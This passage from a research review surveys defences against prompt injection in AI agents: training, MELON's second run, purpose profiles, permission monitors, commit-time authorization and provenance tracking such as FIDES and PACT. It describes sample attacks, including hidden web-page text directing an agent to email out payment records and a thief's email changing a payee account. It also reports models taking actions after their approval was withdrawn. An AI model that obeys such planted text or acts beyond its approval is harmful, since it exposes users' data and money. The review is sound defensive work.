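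*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to restate the user's goal and look for planted commands before acting. The attack success rate fell from 16.97% to 1.05%. Most of this improvement came from the training. Giving the untrained model the same instructions in its prompt reduced the rate only to 14.75%, and raised it on banking tasks from 31.25% to 36.81%.

Where a detector might raise false alarms, a trained model may abandon or botch ordinary tasks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PIPETTE*, using AgentDojo without any attacks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of tasks before training, 26–30% after reinforcement learning and 15–16% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B lost much less. One likely reason for the losses under reinforcement learning is that the model gets zero reward whether it gives up or obeys the attacker, so it learns little about which mistake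 it made.

### Why more training attacks can produce a weaker agent

Developers often use another model to generate the training attacks. The same study found that choosing the generator that succeeds most often can make the training less effective.

The researchers ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. PISmith also collected more working attacks against Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained separate copies of each agent on the two collections and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful attack worked.

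| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Both agents in each comparison had been trained, so this doesn't show that training left agents easier to hijack than no training. The evidence is thin, since only the first row shows a difference of more than two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

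The proposed explanation is that a generator finds one trick that works and keeps rewording it. Both generators encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the strategies in each collection explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or declined early on. PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator, earns extra reward for new strategies and reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. These scores support the explanation, though language models both described the strategies and graded the matches.

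PIPETTE also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. According to Zorz, after this training, prewritten attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, and attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training, so resistance to injection doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

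### How well current models resist injection

Those experiments used small models. The major laboratories also train their models against injection and report the results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. The results vary widely by setting. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 card, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

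If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded in almost every test case within 30 attempts. Some cases must therefore be much harder to attack than others. But for an attacker who can send hundreds of emails, the success rate after 200 attempts matters more than the rate after one.

Newer models seem to resist attacks better in coding. Digital Applied (2026) cites an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% in coding for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

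Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reached a less favourable conclusion from the same system card. It found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. It found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both accounts of Mythos 5 can be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. The June figures also predate the newer versions Anthropic released in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A company choosing a model for its accounts assistant would need results for an agent that reads email and makes payments, because a good score in coding may not carry over.

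### Running the agent without the user's request

A developer who can't retrain the model can still test whether its plan depends on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by running the agent twice.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their inbox, and the agent is about to send a file to a stranger. The software runs the same model again on the same emails, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the second run also tries to send the file, an email probably prompted the action, and the software stops the agent. The software compares tool calls by similarity of meaning, since two calls can do the same thing with slightly different inputs. It also stores earlier calls from the second run, because that run has no user task to finish first and may follow a planted command sooner.

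Zhu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with four standard attacks. These attacks were fixed in advance, and all three models are now old.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

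With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these requests are real security risks, but the users did ask for the work, and the alarm ended it. Repeating the user's request during the run recovered much of the lost usefulness. The agent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

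MELON checks only tool calls, so it can miss harm done through the agent's written reply. Such harm accounted for about 73% of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined. EchoLeak also leaked data through a reply.

The paper's title calls the defence "provable," which refers to a version that uses many neutral tasks and averages their verdicts. If n is the number of neutral tasks, θ the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity score on harmless runs, then

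probability of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the limit is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, apparently by mistake.) A similar formula gives a limit for missed attacks. Both formulas assume that the checks make mistakes independently, but 100 runs of the same model on the same emails will probably share many mistakes. They would also take far more computation than the single extra run in the main tests.

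### Signs of diversion inside the model

An injected command may also leave traces in the model's internal activity. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes two detectors that look for these traces. Attention Tracker monitors attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, for a shift from the original instruction to the injected one. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads outside data, using simple classifiers that also work on unfamiliar attacks.

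Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often where their classifier measured the most confusion about roles, which suggests that such signals can be informative. But when a user has asked the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a recipe, those instructions might draw the model's attention away from the request much as an attack would. The signals could then cause false alarms in the same situations where MELON does. Internal signals can also change meaning during a conversation, as the research on factual and non-factual answers found.

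These detectors also need access to the model's activations or attention, which a company doesn't have if it uses a model through someone else's service. Zhu and colleagues left attention tracking out of their comparison for this reason.

### Judging actions by the agent's purpose

The methods so far judge an action against the user's request. That fails when the user is the attacker, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Copty and colleagues at Microsoft instead check whether the agent's behaviour fits the purpose it was deployed for.

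A language model first reads the organization's policies, a description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration, and uses them to write a profile of the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. If the sources conflict, the organization's policies take precedence over the role, and the role over the developer's configuration. The user's request has no authority to change the profile. Because the profile depends on the agent's role, a security agent may analyse a hostile prompt that a travel agent should not handle.

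The researchers tested the profile by having a classifier sort 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse and attacks. F1, the score they used, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The average F1 across the four groups was 45% when the classifier read the original documents and 79% when it read the profile. For innocent requests outside the agent's role, F1 rose from 8% to 76%. The documents contained the relevant information, but the classifier used it much better when it was summarized in the profile.

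In a second test, a monitor had to identify the successful attacks in about 10,500 completed AgentDojo runs. Copty and colleagues compared their monitor with AlignmentCheck, an existing tool that judges the agent's behaviour against the user's request.

| Monitor | Successful attacks flagged | Flags that were correct | Ranking score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 91.2% | 95.9% | 0.909 |
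| Purpose profile | 93.3% | 75.9% | 0.949 |

The profile ranked runs better overall, but at the cutoff used here, about one in four of its flags was false, or roughly 730 false alarms compared with about 100 for AlignmentCheck. A stricter cutoff would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Neither total measures how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, because only 97 of the runs had no attack. The monitor also read each run after it had finished, so in this form it could report a fraudulent payment but not prevent one.

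In simulated conversations, the researchers used the profile earlier, to rewrite or block material before the agent read it. The average success rate across the four groups rose from 69% to 85%, but the rate on legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%.

### When the plan fits the request but the facts are wrong

Most of these checks work best when something has replaced the agent's goal, and some can also catch a goal that has widened. They are much weaker when the agent pursues the right goal but relies on false facts. For example, the manager asks the accounts assistant on Friday to pay the supplier, and the assistant plans to send the money to the account number from the thief's email.

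Training a model to ignore embedded commands doesn't help here, because the email contains no command. MELON's second run includes the email but not the request to pay anyone, so it makes no matching payment. Because the two runs differ, MELON reports no attack. An internal detector would probably find the assistant still focused on the manager's request. A purpose profile would list paying suppliers as the assistant's job.

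Even the ideal version of the March framework can't distinguish this payment from a legitimate one. Its function H uses only the planned action, the run so far and the user's objective, so the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described still applies. Source authorization doesn't help either, because the email contained a fact and no instruction.

Unlike a filter on incoming text, a check on actions can take into account what the agent is about to do with a fact. It can therefore require stronger evidence before the assistant makes a payment than before it saves a note. The software could ask the accounts assistant which facts the payment depends on and what evidence supports each one. For the account number, the assistant might have only one email to cite, or only its own note.

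A purpose profile can include a rule about evidence. For the AgentDojo test, the profiles from Copty and colleagues limited where a tool's inputs could come from. A company could require every account number to come from its approved supplier list. The check would then stop the payment to the thief, even though the manager had asked for the supplier to be paid, provided that the assistant couldn't update the list from an email.

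## Limiting what the agent may do

A rule that payments may go only to approved accounts lets software block any other payment without working out what the manager wanted or what the accounts assistant believes. Such rules act at the permission stage of the attack chain, after the agent has made its plan.

An agent's permission at a given moment is the set of complete requests that the surrounding software would carry out, where a complete request includes the tool's name and every input value. People often use the word more loosely, which runs together three different things:

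- **Exposure:** the tool is on the list that the model reads, so the model can ask for it.
- **Permission to call the tool:** the software will run requests to that tool.
- **Authorization of values:** this particular request, with this amount and this recipient, may go ahead now.

The accounts assistant needs to be able to call a payment tool, but that access doesn't determine whether it may send $4,000 to a particular account on Friday. A format check doesn't determine this either, because the thief's account number has the right number of digits.

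### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents on a framework, a package of ready-made code that runs the loop and the tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit to see whether anything checks the actual values in a model's tool call before the call takes effect.

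All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks the values the model supplies against a policy by default. LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks the format of the inputs, and runs it, though developers can add a human approval step. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the types of action and what the account key can access, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may do more.

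Mellafe Zuvic concludes that these defaults treat exposure as authorization. Only the company using a framework knows which payments are legitimate, but if it assumes the framework checks them, there is no check at all. By contrast, according to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up a decision tied to the specific call and its inputs before running a tool.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model's output to include a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own check, blocked the same request because the new account wasn't on a list of verified ones.

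ScopeGate allows a request only if the policy lists the tool, any restricted values are on their allowed lists, any amount is a real number under a ceiling, and the request carries a key that prevents it from running twice. None of 48 prepared attacks got through, although one had beaten an earlier version by giving the amount as "not a number," a special value that a simple comparison with the ceiling doesn't catch. An attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorized requests in 40 tries, and all 29 failed. The tests are small and come from the system's designer, but the results are believable because comparing values with a list is simple.

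### A check outside the model

ScopeGate is a run-time monitor, a mechanism that computer scientists analysed long before language models. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes monitors that check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break a rule.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the "no file read" state, in which sending is allowed. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which any attempt to send ends the run. The rule applies whatever the program's reason for sending, so an attacker can't get around it by changing that reason.

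A monitor works only if it observes every relevant step, can't be altered by the program, and can stop the program in time. The first condition is hard to meet for agents because they can leak data without calling a tool, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

Schneider also proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a single run breaks at some definite point. A ban on paying unlisted accounts is one example. A monitor cannot enforce a ban on letting a secret influence a message, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading the secret, but this blocks harmless messages too.

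### One task under Progent

Someone still has to write the rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them for each task, while ordinary code enforces them. (This is a different group from Shi, Du and colleagues, who proposed the belief, intention and permission model.)

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for an email with that sender and subject, but they change as the agent works.

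| Step | What happens | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent finds the list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages are added, if an approver agrees |
| 2 | The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice" | Slack messages may now go only to alice |
| 3 | The agent reads 20 emails, one of which tells it to forward the inbox to a stranger | The model that writes the rules may propose allowing email to be sent, and the approver can refuse |
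| 4 | The agent tries to forward the inbox | No rule allows it, so the software blocks it and returns an error |
| 5 | The agent posts the summary to alice | The rules allow it |

Progent separates changes that need approval from those that don't. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Replacing one permitted recipient with another counts as an expansion and needs approval, even though the list of rules gets no longer.

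This guarantees that the agent never gains a permission without approval, but not that a restriction is correct. If a corrupted lookup at step 2 had given the attacker's Slack name instead of the user's, allowing messages only to the attacker would still have narrowed the agent's permissions, and the software would have applied the restriction without asking anyone.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The software approved every expansion automatically in this test, so the result reflects how well the model wrote rules, not the approval guarantee. When the initial rules stayed fixed throughout each task, the attack success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

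Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that approving them needn't take much work. But the researchers had already allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools, and a company that didn't would probably face more requests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand. It also warns that hostile tool results might lead the update process to loosen the rules, and automatic approval does not remove that risk.

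*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. An agent with permission to read a calendar for June can't read July or add an event in June, whether it uses the calendar's programming interface or its web page. This avoids writing separate rules for every tool that reaches the same data, but someone has to maintain a map from each tool and web page to the resources behind it. AC4A also can't yet express a limit such as "purchases under $200." Its permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one meeting could later delete another on the same day. The paper demonstrates the system on case studies and doesn't measure attack success rates.

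### Rechecking approval when the action takes effect

An agent can keep a permission after the approval behind it has ended. Suppose the manager approves a payment at nine and withdraws the approval at ten. The assistant read the approval at nine, so it still pays at eleven. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes commit-time authorization, which checks approval at the last moment when the system can still withhold the action.

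The paper collects 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw. In five, an approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the script the user had approved. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the software did something the approval never covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set is not a measure of how common the problem is across products.

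Under commit-time authorization, the service that carries out an action requires one complete justification for it. The approval must still be in force and match the exact action, the facts the approval relied on must still hold, any required earlier steps must be finished, and the route the request took must still be allowed. The service checks these conditions and performs the action as a single operation, so none of them can change in between.

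Requiring *one* justification to meet every condition prevents a subtle mistake. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of an invoice, the invoice changes, and the manager approves version 8 but then withdraws that second approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find an approval in force (for version 7) and an approval that matches the current invoice (for version 8), and then pay, even though the current version has no approval in force.

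The study tested whether five models would notice such changes themselves, using tasks in which an approval or another condition changed partway through. The models were instructed to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorized action when no extra check was in place.

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
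| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests. The results in the middle column partly reflect missing information, since the agent's ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Still, GPT acted without authority in 8 of those 14 cases and Sonnet in 9. Giving the agents a tool for checking the current status helped GPT much more than Sonnet. GPT's total fell from 25 to 2, while Sonnet still acted without authority in 22 runs. Models mostly follow the rule when they are well informed, but an approval can also change after a model last checks it.

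The check reduced unauthorized actions to zero, but this was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. A better test is whether useful work continued. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs in 12 runs where the approval to publish to the live system silently disappeared. Without the check, they published to the live system in all 12. With it, they never did, and in 11 runs they published to a separately approved test system instead, as their instructions suggested. The check also allowed all 12 publications whose approval remained valid.

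In timing tests, the complete process typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program enforcing the same rule. Simultaneous changes to the same record were a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. The simpler program had the same problem, so the failures come from tying approvals to a version of the record.

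If one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation that expires after a set time. While a reservation is valid, the manager can't cancel the payment by withdrawing approval. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but makes more legitimate requests expire. The scheme can't protect against an action that bypasses the check or a relevant fact that the policy leaves out.

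### Whether fixed permissions must fail

Shi, Du and colleagues argue in the second version of their paper that no fixed set of permissions can secure an agent, and they offer a proof.

1. An agent with memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation that a computer can.
2. An agent is safe if no input could ever lead it to take an action that violates a fixed set of permissions, Π.
3. Suppose that some verifier could examine any agent and always report correctly whether it is safe.
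4. Take any program M and input w. Build an agent whose instructions are to ignore all outside text, run M on w, and delete the computer's root folder if and only if M finishes. Π forbids that deletion.
5. If the verifier calls this agent unsafe, M must finish. If it calls the agent safe, M must run forever.
6. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the verifier can't exist.

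The first premise is an idealization, because a real agent has limited memory and usually a limited number of steps. Someone could in principle examine every possible run, although there would be far too many in practice. The fourth step also assumes that a language model can follow its instructions through an enormous computation without a mistake.

Even if both points are granted, the proof shows only that nobody can predict the behaviour of every agent in advance. It doesn't follow that fixed permissions fail, because a monitor doesn't have to predict anything. The agent in the proof asks to delete the root folder only if M finishes, and the monitor then refuses because Π forbids it. The folder is therefore safe whether or not M finishes, and the permissions don't have to change.

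Schneider defines a monitor as having too little information to predict a program's future steps. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that a check run before the program starts can enforce only properties that some procedure can always decide. A monitor, by contrast, can enforce a ban on writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer just by recognizing a forbidden write before it happens. The paper also corrects Schneider's earlier analysis by showing that real monitors cannot enforce a few of the rules it covered, but a monitor can easily compare an account number with a list.

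Shi, Du and colleagues extend their argument to permissions that depend on the current context. They point out that listing the files in a folder is harmless but may be a step toward deleting them all, an intention that a check on the next action alone would miss. That check would still examine the deletion when the agent requested it. The argument is stronger when every step is allowed separately, as when an agent reads a secret and later sends a message. A monitor that remembers earlier steps can stop some of these sequences, as Schneider's rule about files does.

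They also use Rice's theorem, which limits what any procedure can decide about programs, to argue that no filter can always tell whether a text will divert an agent from its intended task. This limit applies to filters and checks of intention, but it doesn't rule out a payment system that refuses unlisted accounts.

Shi, Du and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out, without a theorem, that permission to read email lets an agent extract password-reset links as well as summarize meeting notes. An agent on the Doubao AI phone, released in China, reportedly showed a similar problem in December 2025. Users had let it tap the screen for them, and it tapped so fast while trying to buy tickets that WeChat, Alipay and other services froze many accounts. This permission failed because it was too broad, although Shi, Du and colleagues present the case as a failure of fixed permissions.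 Their own solution relies on detecting taps less than 100 milliseconds apart, and a fixed rule could impose the same limit.

### Harm within the permissions a task needs

Rules can be narrowed only so far, because the agent must still be able to do its job. The Progent paper explicitly excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle and a planted review persuades it to choose the attacker's brand, the purchase breaks no rule, since the user had left the choice to the agent.

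The thief who sent the fraudulent email about the supplier's bank account can exploit the same freedom when the company has no list of approved payees. The manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier but doesn't give an account number, so the first rules under Progent might allow a payment to any account. The assistant then finds the thief's number in its notes. Restricting the payment to that account narrows the rules, so the change takes effect automatically unless a further rule considers where the number came from.

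Commit-time authorization wouldn't necessarily help either. It requires approval for an exact payment, so a person or program has to turn "pay the supplier" into an amount and an account number. If the account number comes from the assistant's notes, the approval will be current, complete and an exact match for the payment, so the software would have no basis for blocking the payment. The manager might notice the unfamiliar number if asked to confirm it.

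If the software checks payments against a list of approved payees and their accounts, it refuses the payment whatever the assistant believes. Mellafe Zuvic tested a close equivalent, ScopeGate, using messages that presented a change of payout account as a routine finance update. Two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, each requested the unauthorized payout in all ten of their trials. ScopeGate blocked every unauthorized request and, in a separate test, allowed all ten legitimate ones.

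The list is only as secure as the process for changing it. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no entry come from a model's output, even indirectly, so a clerk may not copy the new number from the assistant's summary of the email. But a clerk who copied the number straight from the email, without phoning the supplier, would meet that requirement and still add the thief's number to the list.

Even if the list is accurate, the rules allow some harmful payments. A real supplier can send an invoice for goods it never delivered, and if the amount is below the ceiling, the software will let the assistant pay it.

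## Making permission depend on where information came from

A list of approved payees blocks the thief's account number because it blocks every number that isn't on the list. A more flexible rule would depend on where the number came from. The assistant could pay an account the manager typed in, but not one that appeared in an email. This is belief-aware authorization, and the idea is decades older than language models.

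### Integrity rules and taint tracking

Much of the early work on computer security aimed to keep secrets from leaking. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba at MITRE worked on the reverse problem of keeping unreliable data out. His rules give every program and file an integrity level. Under the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it, so a payroll program could not read a file that anyone can edit. Under a looser version, the low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but reading data below its own level lowers the program to that level, and it can no longer change anything above it.

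The strict rule would make most agents useless, since their job includes reading email and web pages from strangers. Agent designs mostly start from the looser rule and enforce it by taint tracking, in which software marks untrusted data and copies the mark to everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and an operation ⊔ that combines them:

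T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Secrecy labels work similarly. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

In an ordinary program, taint tracking can follow a value through each operation. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model, so Costa and colleagues give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. This is safe but crude. Suppose, for example, that a manager asks an agent to summarize a supplier's web page and email the summary to the finance director, but the page contains hidden text telling the agent to email the company's payment records to an outside address.

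| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's request enters the context | The context is trusted |
| 2 | A tool returns the web page | The page is untrusted |
| 3 | The software adds the page to the context | The context becomes untrusted |
| 4 | The model follows the hidden text and requests an email to the outside address | The request inherits the untrusted label |
| 5 | The policy lets only trusted requests send email | The software blocks the email |

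The software never had to recognize the hidden text as hostile, so rewording it wouldn't help the attacker. But the software would also block the email the manager wanted, because the agent would request that one after reading the page too. The newer designs are meant to block the email to the outside address while letting the summary reach the finance director.

### Planning before reading anything

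CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, has a model write the plan before any untrusted text arrives. According to *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), CaMeL uses the user's request to plan how data should flow, then restricts tool calls to match that plan. A separate, quarantined model processes the untrusted text. In the web page example, the plan would be to fetch the page, summarize it and send the summary to the finance director. The hidden text could still corrupt the summary, but the recipient would be fixed before the page was fetched.

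This works best when someone could write the plan blind. Costa and colleagues make that idea precise. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data, and let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the data are d. A task is data independent if

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

meaning that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turn out to be. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the agent can pass them on unread. Doing today's jobs from a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

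Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 53%, and each task took about nine times as long. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. The second result is therefore weak evidence of protection, though it shows how poorly a fixed plan can suit work that depends on what the agent finds. Wang and colleagues ran these tests to compare CaMeL with their own system, so CaMeL's designers might have configured it better.

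### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes but keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

1. Each tool result arrives with a label. If reading it wouldn't lower the trust of the context, the planning model sees it as usual.
2. Otherwise, the software stores the text in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1."
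3. The model can pass that name to another tool, or have an isolated model with no tools summarize the text. The summary also goes into storage under a name.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the label on the call and the label on each argument, meaning each input value.

In the web page example, the planning model never receives the page. It requests a summary, gets back a name that refers to the summary, and uses that name to email the summary to the finance director. The decision to send and the address both come from a trusted context. Only the body of the email is untrusted, and the policy can allow that.

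Sometimes the planning model has to know what a text says before it can continue. FIDES can then restrict the form of the isolated model's answer. A yes or no carries a single bit, which is too little to contain instructions, so a policy may let the answer influence an important action. The answer can still be wrong, and a false yes to "has this supplier confirmed its new account?" could be enough for the theft to succeed.

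Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic label-tracking agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES. The security therefore comes from the policy checks, and hiding text makes them interfere less with the agent's tasks.

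The formal guarantee covers data that flows directly to a forbidden place, but not what an outsider might infer by watching which tools the agent calls. FIDES also depends on tool descriptions being trustworthy, and they weren't in the WhatsApp attack. In its standard form, it checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, though EchoLeak leaked data through a reply. Costa and colleagues say a developer can extend the checks to replies.

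### A separate rule for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that the main mistake in earlier defences is to judge each tool call as a whole. They illustrate this with two emails whose body text comes from a web page. The user chose the recipient of the first, but the web page also supplied the recipient of the second. A monitor that refuses every call influenced by outside text blocks the first email, which is harmless, while one that tolerates outside text anywhere in a call allows the second, which is an attack.

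The PACT system assigns a role to each argument in a tool call. Targets (recipients, web addresses, account numbers), commands and credentials determine how the agent uses its powers, so they need a trustworthy source. Content, such as the body of an email, may come from anywhere. Two further roles cover arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. When values are combined, PACT records every source and gives the result the trust level of the least trusted one. Before a call runs, PACT checks whether each argument's sources meet the requirements of its role.

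Costa and colleagues illustrate FIDES with a message whose recipient must be trusted but whose text need not be. Fan and colleagues use nearly the same example for PACT, so their description of FIDES as a system that judges whole calls is not quite fair. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way to assign them automatically.

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which the software received the correct role and source for every value. They compared it with their own simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL.

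| Defence, with perfect labels | Harmless actions allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| FIDES, simplified | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL, simplified | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
| PACT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

PACT's perfect score follows almost directly from its design, since each scenario depends on whether outside text fills a protected argument. The score confirms that the rule works when the labels are correct. In a related test, removing the record of earlier sources cut the share of attacks blocked from 100% to 80%, because a value from a web page could look clean after another tool reformatted it.

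On AgentDojo, the software had to infer the labels. Fixed rules matched values to their sources where they could, a language model judged some of the rest, and uncertain cases got low trust. The table covers the three models that Fan and colleagues describe as strongest. CaMeL and PACT each blocked all 27 attacks on these models. (For the other two models, the paper's text and table disagree about PACT's security.)

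| Model, with inferred labels | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 1 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT kept more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL, but the evidence for its security is weaker than "100%" suggests. On Qwen-max, PACT stopped one attack, and the agent completed eight fewer tasks with it than without it. CaMeL's figures also vary between evaluations. Wang and colleagues reported that it completed 48% of AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o mini, against 30.9% in the comparison with PACT, though their undefended agent also completed more tasks.

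In a check on 20 real MCP tools, the automatic process chose the right role for 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance for 77.4%. Many of these errors only block legitimate work, because the software treats uncertain cases as unsafe. Errors that favour the attacker matter much more. The share of attacks blocked fell to 40% when Fan and colleagues deliberately labeled every target as content, but was 88% when they mislabeled half of all arguments at random.

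### Comparing the agent's actions with a clean plan

Wang and colleagues' AuthGraph has a planning model write down the expected steps in advance and, for each sensitive value, which tools may supply it. The planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. If the user asks for a flight and a hotel, for example, the flight code must come from the flight search.

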